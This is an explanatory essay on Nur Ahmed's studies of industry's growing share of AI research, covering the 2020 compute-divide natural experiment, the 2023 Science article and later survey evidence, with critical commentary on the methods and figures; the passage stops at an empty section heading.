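# Nur Ahmed on industry dominance of AI research and the compute divide

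## Nur Ahmed's research and the question behind it

Nur Ahmed is a management scholar who measures how research in artificial intelligence (AI) has moved from universities to companies. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and the computer scientist Muntasir Wahed linked the growing presence of large technology firms at computer science conferences to unequal access to compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. They named the gap between those firms and non-elite universities the "compute divide". They use "de-democratization" to describe the gap's effect on a field, where research becomes concentrated in fewer organisations because it needs costly resources. In 2023 Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a *Science* article measuring industry's share of the field's resources and results.

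The question behind the counting is who controls AI research. If only a handful of organisations can afford to do leading work, they largely decide what the field studies. Ahmed raised this concern in the University of Arkansas' *Walton Professor Featured for Research on AI Development and Public Supercomputing*, arguing that companies are good at commercialising ideas that benefit the public but "often less inclined to prioritize the safety aspects of innovation".

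Ahmed has an engineering degree in computer science and worked as a software engineer at Samsung's research laboratories in Bangladesh, India and South Korea. He then took a doctorate at Ivey Business School in Canada in strategy, the branch of management that studies why some firms outcompete others. After that, he held a postdoctoral post at MIT, in the Sloan School of Management and Thompson's research group, FutureTech. He is now an assistant professor in the strategy and entrepreneurship department of the University of Arkansas's Walton College of Business (*Walton Faculty Listing*) and remains an affiliate professor at MIT FutureTech (*Nur Ahmed* profile). Reflecting his doctoral training, he studies who owns the resources a method needs, rather than which method performs best, the question a computer scientist might ask.

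FutureTech receives funding from some of the companies that such research concerns. In their 2023 Brookings policy article, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, Ahmed and Thompson listed FutureTech's funders as Accenture, Microsoft, IBM, the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures, an MIT accelerator, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US National Science Foundation. They declared no other support from anyone with an interest in the article. Microsoft has a stake in how policymakers see industry's dominance, but it would be odd for the company to fund an article in order to promote its interests when that article calls for public alternatives to corporate AI.

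### What changed in 2012

Deep learning, the method behind nearly all of the AI in these studies, builds models out of layers of simple connected units that crudely imitate neurons. Each connection has an adjustable number called a parameter. To train a model, researchers run examples through it, measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this with new batches of examples for as long as the budget lasts. The arithmetic is easy, but there is an enormous amount of it, and much of it can run in parallel.

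That last property suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games and animation, which also require many small calculations at once. Researchers began using GPUs for AI in the late 2000s, when neural networks still had a poor reputation. Ahmed and Wahed quote a 2009 judgement that such models were "too slow for large-scale applications".

The ImageNet contest changed that reputation. Since 2010 its organisers had invited teams to submit programs that classify images and detect the objects in them. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a deep learning model trained on GPUs, and won by a margin that surprised the field. The contest's organiser called deep learning's success an "unexpected outcome". Alex Krizhevsky, one of the winners, later recalled that offers to buy the team out began arriving within weeks. The breakthrough had come from a university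 rather than a company. Deep learning became expensive afterwards, as researchers found that models kept improving with more compute and more data.

Ahmed and Wahed divide the history of AI at 2012. According to the estimates they cite, the compute used in AI research doubled about every two years until 2011, or grew roughly 40% a year, in step with the general improvement of computer chips. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, which is a more than elevenfold increase each year. Most researchers had previously worked on the same general-purpose machines and competed mainly on their ideas. Now some had specialised hardware while others did not, and large firms began to design their own chips. As an illustration of the cost, Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimated $35 million to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. The robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon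 University, which they describe as the world's largest, had an annual budget of $90 million.

Ahmed counts conference papers to see who takes part in this research. In most sciences, careers depend on journal articles. Computer scientists instead submit full papers to annual conferences, where reviewers select among them, and universities give those papers real weight in tenure decisions. A count of papers at the leading conferences is therefore a fair measure of who shapes the public side of the field, though it excludes work that companies keep private.

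### Three inputs and a model of research output

In Ahmed's account, AI research runs on compute, data and skilled researchers, and large companies have the advantage in all three. They own data centres, and their products generate data that no university could collect. One of the examples in Brookings is the 100 billion messages a day that people sent over WhatsApp in 2020. WhatsApp encrypts what its users write, so the figure is better evidence of the scale of the traffic than of usable training material.

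Industry has an advantage in people even though universities train the researchers. Ahmed and Wahed point out that nobody fully understands why deep learning works, so much of the skill is tacit and comes from long experimentation rather than textbooks. That makes experienced researchers hard to replace and expensive to keep. Ahmed and Wahed cite the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that large firms hired 180 faculty members away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

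To turn these observations into a prediction, Ahmed and Wahed borrow a simple model from the economics of science:

KP = f(knowledge, skills, materials, equipment, effort)

KP stands for knowledge production, which they measure as the number of papers an organisation publishes. They assume that each input has a positive marginal product, meaning that increasing it while holding the others constant yields more research. In AI, datasets are the materials and compute is the equipment. An organisation can use inputs it doesn't own, as when a university writes a paper with a company and uses the company's machines.

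Two departments with equally able and hard-working staff, one rich and one poor, should produce about the same output while the standard equipment is a computer that both can afford. If a competitive experiment comes to need a large cluster of GPUs, and the rich department buys one or attracts a corporate partner that has one while the poor department does neither, the rich department will publish more papers even though nobody's talent has changed. The economist Paula Stephan made the general point in 2012, writing that costly equipment "can increase the disparity between the haves and have-nots".

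Earlier technology had often narrowed the gap between elite and other institutions. Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet, made it cheaper to collaborate at a distance, and Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb found that researchers at mid-tier universities gained more from it than those at elite ones. Waverly Ding and colleagues found that information technology more broadly also brought larger benefits to women and to scientists outside elite institutions. Ahmed and Wahed reason that a tool which lowers the cost of research lets poorer institutions catch up, and that deep learning raised the cost.

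The model does not fully support the conclusion they draw from it. They expect non-elite universities to publish less in absolute terms, but nothing in the equation takes away the computers those universities already have. Their output would fall only if something, probably competition, made the same resources less useful for getting published. Reviewers at a selective conference compare submissions with one another, so a result that would have impressed them in 2010 may look weak beside one from a much larger model. The 2020 study focuses mainly on using data to test whether output actually fell.

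### Why universities cannot simply keep basic research

Ahmed and Thompson think AI is unlikely to adopt the division of labor that much of science has settled into over the past thirty years, in which universities do basic research on public grants and leave the expensive applied work to companies. Corporate laboratories such as Xerox PARC shrank during that period. Ahmed and Thompson base their view on an argument from the political scientist Donald Stokes.

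In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes sorted research by whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the structure of the atom, while Thomas Edison wanted a working light bulb. Louis Pasteur studied microbes both to understand them and to stop them from spoiling food and causing disease. Ahmed and Thompson place AI research in the same category as Pasteur's work, which is both basic and applied.

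Their example is the transformer, a neural network design that lets a model relate every part of a text to every other part. Researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, introduced it in 2017. It was a basic result about how to process sequences. Companies built it into their models almost immediately, and ChatGPT depends on it. When a fundamental discovery can pay off that quickly, a company has good commercial reasons to look for the next one itself, and it will not leave basic research to universities.

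One example is not enough to support the whole claim. Some basic AI research, such as mathematical theory about why trained models cope with unfamiliar data, leads to no immediate product and needs little hardware. The argument is strongest for discoveries whose value shows only in large models. Ahmed and Thompson are concerned with these discoveries, and they conclude that policy should keep academics able to take part in cutting-edge research instead of limiting them to less prominent work.

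### What scarce scientists can demand

Google described the transformer in a public conference paper, and a rival, OpenAI, used it to build ChatGPT. Unlike a patent, a paper gives the company that publishes it no property right, and it shows competitors what works. In a separate line of research, Ahmed studies why companies let their researchers publish.

In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed argues that firms publish AI research to recruit scientists. ("Appropriation" means how a firm captures the profit from its own ideas.) Scientists like to publish and employers would rather they did not, so the outcome depends on which side needs the other more. Ahmed combined 200 million job advertisements with 1.1 million publications from the US AI industry and found that firms trying harder to recruit AI staff published more AI papers, mainly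 in the fields where they were hiring. A company that expands its AI research will both hire and publish, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that recruitment leads firms to publish. Ahmed therefore used differences in how exposed each firm was to AI, assuming that exposure raises the demand for scientists without directly raising publication. Readers may doubt that assumption, because a firm with more exposure to AI may also have more AI work worth writing about.

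In *The Big Reveal*, a version from July 2022, Ahmed reported that the effect was strongest when firms sought highly skilled people, such as those with doctorates. The shortage of scientists did not lead firms to disclose more projects in both patents and papers at the same time. Ahmed also found that the papers firms released were less commercially valuable. Employers seem to offer the chance to publish as part of scientists' compensation, and to choose the papers whose release hurts the business least.

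Publishing brings scientists job prospects as well as peer recognition. Wu (2023), in *Reveal or Conceal?*, argues that conference proceedings let other employers see what a researcher can do. An employer that lets its staff publish therefore also makes their abilities visible to its rivals. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

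Bargaining power also does not make a company as open as a university. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. But the top 1% of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a premium five times as large as in 2001. Ahmed's data also predate ChatGPT. By 2023, Ahmed and Thompson were complaining that OpenAI had not disclosed that system's training data and methods.

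In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (2024), Ahmed and Nan Jia, a strategy scholar at the University of Southern California, applied the same reasoning to ethics. AI scientists often press their employers to adopt responsible AI principles, which are public commitments on matters such as privacy, fairness and transparency. Firms have reasons to resist because these commitments can delay products or lose them contracts. In 2018, after employees had protested against an earlier military project, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with its new AI principles. Ahmed and Jia expected that firms would adopt such principles more often if they badly needed AI scientists.

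No register of such principles existed, so six research assistants searched the web for those of 8,734 firms with AI patents or AI job advertisements. They found 125 sets, from about 1.4% of the firms. Ahmed and Jia then measured each firm's demand for AI scientists by its advertisements for AI jobs that required a doctorate. Each one-unit rise in demand, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with 22% higher odds of having principles. This is a modest difference, equivalent to going from a 4.7% chance of adoption, the average in their summary statistics, to about 5.6%.

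The details partly support the bargaining explanation. A firm's AI publications predicted whether it adopted principles, but its AI patents did not, which suggests a link to research scientists rather than to AI business in general. Demand for deep learning specialists, the scarcest group, was also associated with 22% higher odds of adoption, while demand for other AI scientists showed no clear relationship. Firms that wrote more papers with universities were also more likely to have principles. Ahmed and Jia interpret this as academic influence, since universities do most responsible AI research. Companies do little of it, as Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) found in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*.

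The main regressions use only 496 observations, fewer than the figure of 8,700 firms suggests, because Ahmed and Jia had data on research spending for only that many. They concede that some unobserved factor could drive both hiring and principles. For example, a firm that does a lot of AI research may notice the dangers sooner. When they included AI research alongside the demand for deep learning scientists, only the demand remained statistically significant, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. They also recorded whether a firm had posted principles but not whether it followed them, and they note that many firms cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs.

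## The 2020 study: a natural experiment on who publishes AI research

To test whether deep learning pushed poorer universities out of AI research, Ahmed and Wahed had to estimate how much each group of organisations would have published without it. They treated the 2012 ImageNet result as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some subjects but not similar ones. In their view, the unexpected result transformed AI conferences but barely affected the rest of computer science, so they could use those other fields to estimate what would have happened in AI without the breakthrough.

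### Building the counterfactual

Ahmed and Wahed took their list of conferences from csrankings.org, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers at the most prestigious venues. They collected the papers from Scopus, a publications database that records authors' affiliations. After they dropped any year of a conference with fewer than 25 papers, they had 171,394 papers from 57 conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences cover general AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing. The other 47 cover fields such as security, databases and software engineering.

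They sorted affiliations into groups. They defined large technology firms as the 46 technology companies on *Fortune*'s 2018 list of the world's 500 largest companies. They divided universities by QS World University Ranking into elite (1–50), mid-tier (201–300) and lower-tier (301–500), with two further groups between elite and mid-tier.

The usual way to analyse an event like this is difference-in-differences. Suppose firms' papers rose from 20 to 70 at an AI conference and from 20 to 30 at a security conference. The method subtracts the security conference's rise of 10 from the AI conference's rise of 50 and attributes the remaining 40 to the event. This is valid only if the two conferences would have followed parallel paths without the event. Ahmed and Wahed plotted firms' share of papers at each conference but could not confirm that the paths were parallel, so they rejected the method.

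They used the generalized synthetic control method instead. An ordinary synthetic control is a weighted average of unaffected cases that tracks the affected case closely before the event. The generalized version handles many affected cases at once and lets each conference respond differently to trends that run through the whole field. Its equation is:

Yᵢₜ = δᵢₜθᵢₜ + xᵢₜ′β + λᵢ′fₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ

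Y is the number of papers from one group, say elite universities, at conference i in year t. δ equals 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onwards and 0 otherwise, so θ is the effect of the shock. x is the total number of papers at the conference, and β is the number of papers the group can normally expect to gain for each extra paper there. f represents unobserved trends across computer science, such as a hiring boom, and λ is how strongly they affect each conference. α and η account for differences between conferences that stay constant over time and differences between years that all conferences share, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

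Ahmed and Wahed estimate the common trends from the 47 control conferences. They then find the value of λ that best reproduces each AI conference's record before 2012, and use it to project that conference forward without the shock. They subtract this counterfactual from the actual number of papers to get the effect for that conference and year, and report the average over all AI conferences from 2012 to 2019.

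### Who gained and who lost

Ahmed and Wahed counted papers in two ways. In the main count, a paper counts once for every group with at least one author on it, so a paper by a Google researcher and an MIT professor counts once for large technology firms and once for elite universities. In the recount, they divide one point per paper equally among its authors, then divide each author's share equally among that author's employers. Yann LeCun, for example, worked for both New York University and Facebook, so on a two-author paper each of his employers would get a quarter of a point from him.

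The table gives the estimated effects in papers per AI conference per year.

| Group | Main count | Author-weighted recount |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| Large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
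| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

A few very large companies account for much of the corporate gain. When Ahmed and Wahed removed the ten biggest technology firms, the effect for all firms fell from 46.6 papers to 19.9. Large companies outside the technology sector showed no detectable change. These figures are averages over time. The effect for large technology firms was small until 2014 but reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019.

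Most of the new corporate papers had university co-authors. Papers by firms alone rose by about 8 per conference per year, while papers that firms wrote with universities rose by 41. Elite universities co-wrote 26 of those and lower-tier universities only 4. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that the partners traded resources, with firms supplying compute and data and elite universities supplying scientists.

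These collaborations explain why universities ranked 51–200 hold steady in the main count but lose ground in the recount. In the main count, a university gets full credit for a joint paper even if most of the authors work for a company. The recount removes that full credit, but it is also zero-sum, so when firms and elite universities get more points from a given number of papers, other institutions must get fewer.

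The paper's text is unreliable on some of these numbers. Ahmed and Wahed write at one point that mid-tier universities published 8 fewer papers, but their table gives 14.3. They also say that elite universities gained more than 320 papers per year, but that is the total over eight years. Their figure of 25% for how far lower-tier universities fell below the counterfactual is probably too high. They divided the shortfall of 5.6 papers by 22, the average number of lower-tier papers across all 57 conferences and all twenty years. They should have divided it by the number the counterfactual predicts for AI conferences after 2012, which were much larger than average.

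### Checking the estimates

A placebo test applies the method where no effect is expected. Ahmed and Wahed pretended that the shock had hit two software engineering conferences, and found no significant effect on large technology firms' papers there. They then moved the date of the shock to 2009 and again found no significant effect in the years before 2012 (p = 0.34). Both results are good evidence that the method doesn't produce false increases in corporate publishing. But the placebo results they present in detail are for large technology firms, so they are weaker support for the claim about universities.

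Using rankings from 2018 is another problem, because success in deep learning could itself have raised a university's rank. Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis with the 2011 QS ranking and got similar results, with elite universities gaining 37 papers and mid-tier ones losing 14. The pattern was weaker with the US News ranking: the elite gain halved to 19, the mid-tier loss stayed at about 15, and the lower-tier loss was no longer statistically significant. The mid-tier loss is therefore the most robust finding about non-elite universities.

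The 47 control conferences include some in robotics, computer graphics and information retrieval, fields that all adopted deep learning during the 2010s. If firms also expanded their presence at those conferences, the counterfactual is too high and the study understates their gain in AI.

Ahmed and Wahed worry about the opposite error, that firms may have moved researchers from other fields into AI, which would lower the counterfactual and exaggerate the effect in later years. They reply that companies had been cutting back on public research overall and publish only when it helps them, so a rise in AI papers runs against the trend. This makes the rise more striking but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that cut its database research to pay for AI research would produce the same pattern. Ahmed and Wahed also concede that they looked only at top venues, but argue that those venues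 set the field's agenda.

### Smaller than expected, or smaller?

Even if every estimate is right, a group of universities could publish fewer papers than it would have without the shock and still publish more than before. The equation holds conference size constant, and AI conferences grew enormously. For lower-tier publishing universities, β is 0.155, so they would be expected to publish about 155 more papers at a conference that grew by 1,000. If the shock reduced that by 5.6, they would still publish about 149 more than before.

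Controlling for conference size also creates a statistical problem. Deep learning helped AI conferences grow, so the control is partly a result of the event under study. With conference size held fixed, Ahmed and Wahed measure how the shock changed the division of available places but leave out any places it created. Their production model predicted that non-elite universities would publish less. The evidence supports the weaker claim that these universities got a smaller share of a fast-growing field than they would otherwise have had. Ahmed and Wahed call this "crowding out", which is a fair description if it refers to share.

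### Does compute explain the divergence?

The 2012 shock raised the value of compute, large datasets and deep learning specialists at the same time, so the estimates above combine the effects of all three. Ahmed and Wahed offer two further pieces of evidence that compute in particular was responsible.

One regression uses OpenAI's estimates of the compute behind each year's best-known AI models to test whether a group's papers at AI conferences after 2012 rose faster when compute was higher. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days, each the work done in a day by a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. For all firms, the coefficient is 0.0007 papers per petaflop/s-day. The standard deviation of the compute series is about 41,700 petaflop/s-days, so an increase of that size corresponds to 0.0007 × 41,700 ≈ 29 more papers per conference per year. The coefficient is 0.0001 for elite universities,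 or about 4 more papers, and −0.0001 for mid-tier and lower-tier universities, or about 4 fewer.

This is weak evidence because the series has one value per year, which every organisation shares, so it doesn't show who had access to compute. Anything else that rose quickly in the late 2010s, such as salaries, datasets or excitement about AI, would produce a similar result.

The series is also dominated by 2019. It averages 10,981 over twenty years and reaches 186,000 in 2019, about 85% of the total. The other nineteen years add up to less than 34,000, so the "one standard deviation" in the example is more than the compute of any year before 2019. The 2019 value may be an extrapolation rather than a measurement. *AI and Compute* gives the 3.4-month doubling time for 2012 to 2018, and Ahmed and Wahed mention that OpenAI extrapolated its data to get yearly figures.

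Ahmed and Wahed's other evidence comes from the words in abstracts. They took papers from AAAI, a leading general AI conference, for 2012–2018 and scored terms with a standard measure, TF-IDF. It multiplies how often a term occurs in an abstract by the logarithm of the ratio of all abstracts to those that contain the term. A term that appears in every abstract scores zero, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, while one used often in only a few abstracts scores highly.

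Large technology firms scored highest on deep learning terms such as "convolutional neural network". Firms and elite universities mentioned GPUs more than lower-tier universities did. Lower-tier universities wrote more about computational cost and about older techniques that need less computing power, such as support vector machines. Abstracts from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, showed a similar pattern. Ahmed and Wahed introduced the term "compute divide" based on this comparison.

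The words are better evidence than the regression because they differ between organisations as the theory predicts. Researchers who lack GPUs should choose methods that don't need them and worry about cost. But a department that never managed to hire a deep learning specialist would also keep working on support vector machines. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence only "partly" to compute, and their data cannot show how large that part is.

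### What researchers say holds them back

In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers on this question. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They listed 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in leading AI venues between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. In 2022 they received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

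Respondents considered talent much more important than compute. When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% said specialised knowledge or skill was very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Academics had spent less on compute than industry researchers, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in the GPU hours the two groups had used.

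Lack of compute was rarely the main constraint on respondents' work, but it was a common one, and 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because of it. The heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough, and academics among them worried more than any other group. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to report that their needs had outgrown their access over the previous two years.

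The survey had a response rate below 2% and was done before ChatGPT. A 2023 CSET report has the same findings, but it isn't independent confirmation because both publications came from one survey, according to the archive of materials for CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*.

Compute could have reshaped who publishes even if most researchers don't regard it as their main problem, because people choose projects they are able to finish. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher who gave up on large models years ago and now works on projects that need little compute can truthfully answer that compute is not what holds the work back. The sample also consists largely of people who had published in leading venues, so it would tend to miss anyone the competition had already shut out.

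The survey still counts against attributing the 2020 study's results almost entirely to hardware. If researchers would spend money on talent first, some of the firms' advantage after 2012 probably came from the salaries they could pay. Ahmed and Wahed include talent in their model, so the survey changes the emphasis of their account more than its substance.

### What academics can do with the compute they have

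Other surveys suggest that the sharpest inequality is between a few people with enormous resources and everyone else. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, surveyed 312 language-processing researchers in July 2021. Lack of compute had stopped 57% of them from running an experiment that mattered to a project. Of the 229 who reported how many GPUs they had access to, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people had access to 86% of the total. Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between academia and industry, but with data this skewed and groups this small, the test could easily have missed a real one.

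The typical academic's position had not improved much by April 2024, when Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud compute. Their figures also weaken the finding that academics and companies use similar amounts of GPU time. An A100, a chip built for data centres, does more than four times as many calculations per second as the desktop RTX 3090 that many academics use, so equal hours can mean very unequal amounts of work.

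Khandelwal and colleagues then measured what such equipment can do. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. With careful optimisation, four A100s could repeat the training in 18 days. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four chips 170 days, far longer than almost any academic can reserve them. University researchers can therefore run controlled experiments on small models, but most cannot train anything close to the most capable models, known as frontier models.

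Much published research doesn't require that. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 accepted papers from 2022–2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other work builds on. Among papers that disclosed their hardware, the median used four GPUs, and compute was not strongly related to whether the senior author worked in academia or industry, though industry dominated the very top of the range. At one conference that releases its rejected submissions, rejected papers used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar, which is evidence against the idea that reviewers simply reward bigger experiments. But only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it had used, and submissions don't include experiments that people never attempted.

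Compute and influence are also only loosely linked. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 language-processing papers from 2020–2025. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for at least 84% of all reported GPU capability but at most 32% of citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. The study shows that modest hardware can support influential work, but because it covered only papers accepted at leading conferences, it doesn't show how many researchers needed more hardware to be accepted.

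Most of this evidence compares academia with industry, whereas Ahmed and Wahed placed the divide between large firms and non-elite universities. An average for academia hides large differences between universities. Khandelwal and colleagues heard from a professor at an American liberal arts college that had four GPUs in a desktop computer, and from a Swiss researcher whose country's universities were about to share 10,000 of the newest chips. The gap in research spending is also widening among American computing departments that award doctorates. In the latest year of data cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while at the 10th and 25th percentiles it barely changed.

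## The 2023 Science article: counting industry's share of inputs and results

The 2020 study estimated how deep learning had changed each group's output of conference papers. In their *Science* article, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson instead counted how much of the field industry held. They used no control group and did not estimate what caused the trends. The three-page article appeared in March 2023 in the journal's Policy Forum, a section for arguments about policy. Its evidence consists of shares and totals, most of which end in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Readers can check these counts more easily than a synthetic control, but each count depends on a decision about what to count as industry.

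### People, machines and money

In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry. By 2020, almost 70% did. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson note that this share was already higher than in many sciences and would probably soon pass the average for engineering. Most graduates of a technical field normally work for companies, so AI stands out for the speed of the change.

Companies also hired eight times as many AI professors a year as they had in 2006, while the total number of computer science research faculty grew far more slowly. The article reports this hiring only as a multiple of its 2006 level, so readers cannot see how few people moved. Gofman and Jin counted 180 departures between 2004 and 2018, or about 12 a year, though even small losses can matter in a young field. In Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, an article from MIT's business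 school, Ahmed worried that too few academics would remain to train the next generation.

To compare compute, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson counted the parameters in models that classify ImageNet pictures. In 2021 the average industry model had 29 times as many as the average academic one. Parameters are a reasonable stand-in for compute because, for a given design and amount of training data, doubling them roughly doubles the arithmetic. But a small model trained on far more data can need more compute than a large one, and some designs use only a fraction of their parameters on each input. A few giant models can also raise an average a lot, so the typical gap was probably smaller than 29-fold.

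Academics might build smaller models because they prefer them, so the gap in model size doesn't prove that they lack hardware. For evidence of a shortage, the article cites Canada's national computing platform, where academic demand for GPUs had risen 25-fold since 2013 and supply had recently met only 20% of it. These figures are better evidence than model size, but they may overstate the shortage, because researchers who expect to receive a fifth of what they request have a reason to request more than they need. The figures also measure something different from the Gelles survey, in which most researchers put talent ahead of compute.

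The spending comparison is the weakest of the article's measures. Industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion and the European Commission planned to spend the equivalent of $1.2 billion. The ratio of industry to public spending is therefore more than 100 to 1, but the industry figure is a world total that includes much besides research, and the public figures omit military budgets, China and the national governments of Europe. The article also quotes an estimate that covers both sectors within the European Union, where 67% of investment is private and 33% public, a ratio of 2 to 1. The article's narrower comparison with a single company is more informative.
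Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019, as much as all those US agencies allocated to AI two years later.

### Papers, models and benchmarks

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured results in three ways, each with its own rule for crediting industry.

| Result | Industry's earlier share | Industry's later share | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) | At least one author works for a company |
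| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) | Ten largest by parameters, averaged over three years |
| Benchmark leadership | 62% of the time (before 2017) | 91% of the time (since 2020) | A company holds the record, alone or with a university |

The rule for classifying papers is generous to industry, since a paper by ten professors and one company employee counts as an industry paper. Ahmed and his coauthors report that other definitions gave similar results. Even under this rule, most papers at the leading conferences in 2020 had no company author.

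The figure for models is much more dramatic, partly because it covers so few models. With ten models a year, a single model moves that year's share by ten percentage points. Averaging over three years smooths the jumps but doesn't add much information. The measure also favors large models, and size is what money buys most directly. It shows who can build the largest systems but leaves out smaller models that may have been just as important scientifically.

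A benchmark is a standard test on which researchers compare models, such as classifying the pictures in ImageNet. The article follows 20 benchmarks, in areas from machine translation to robotics, and measures the share of time each sector held the best score. In sentiment analysis, which identifies the emotional tone of a text, academia led 77% of the time until 2017, but since 2020 companies have always led, alone or with universities. Because the article measures time, a company still counts as the leader on an old test that nobody is trying to beat anymore. The measure also credits joint work to industry. Across all 20 benchmarks, the share of time that universities led without companies fell from 38% to 9%, but some of the academics who dropped out of that count were still setting records with co-authors from companies.

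Ahmed told Eastwood that benchmarks also steer research, because academics who compete on tests that industry sets are more likely to follow industry's lead than to think differently. The results from the 20 benchmarks can't confirm this, because the article records who won but not who designed the tests.

Ahmed and his coauthors grant that industry's investment has real benefits. Companies turn research into better products, and machine translation has increased international trade. Academics also depend on corporate tools. Many build their models with PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software libraries developed by Meta and Google, and Meta had also released a large language model, OPT, for others to use. Thompson told Eastwood that industry's success at research "isn't something to vilify". But he and his coauthors worry that if every leading model comes from a company, nobody may build the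 tools that the public needs but that make no profit.

### The counts since 2021

The figures for 2020 and 2021 are old, but industry still leads in building models. In 2024 it produced nearly 90% of notable AI models and academia produced none, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Allen and Taufer cite. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses the same database and attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, to industry. Five more were collaborations between industry and academia, two came from other organisations and one came from academia alone. Epoch's list for 2026 is still incomplete.

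The 96% figure covers the ten largest models a year, while the 91.6% figure covers every model that Epoch considers notable, so the difference does not show a decline in industry's share. A model qualifies as notable if it advances the state of the art, attracts many citations, has historical significance, reaches a million monthly users or costs more than $1 million to train, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). Companies have an advantage on the last two criteria. Epoch calls a model a collaboration only if industry and academia each supply at least 30% of its authors, so a mostly corporate team with a few professors counts as industry. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the 2025 models and the University of Illinois to three, although only one model in the whole list counts as academic.

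Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, partly corrected for this bias by excluding models that were notable only for wide use or prominent deployment. Among the quarter of remaining models that used the most compute for their time, the share built by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s, while the share built entirely by company researchers reached 81% in 2022. The selection criteria therefore don't explain industry's rise. However, Thompson was a co-author and both teams used the same database of models, so the study is not an independent replication.

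Nobody can now reliably extend the *Science* article's series on model size. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. The largest published counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while training compute, which outsiders can estimate by other means, has kept rising. Parameter count has also become a poorer guide to a model's ability. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

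The trend toward industry has reversed more for new PhDs than for models. Stanford HAI reports that 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024 and 31.59% to academia. Between 2022 and 2024, the number entering industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share of graduates who went to companies, universities or government therefore fell from 77% to 65%. Only the number entering industry was flat, though Stanford HAI's online summary describes the share that way.

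The longer series also changes how the brain drain should be understood. Universities hired 72 new AI PhDs in 2010 and 61 in 2020, so industry's gains in talent over that decade came mostly from growth in the number of graduates. The recent recovery is encouraging for universities, but it amounts to only 66 more people a year, and some of them probably hold postdoctoral posts that will end within a few years.

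### Do companies publish less?

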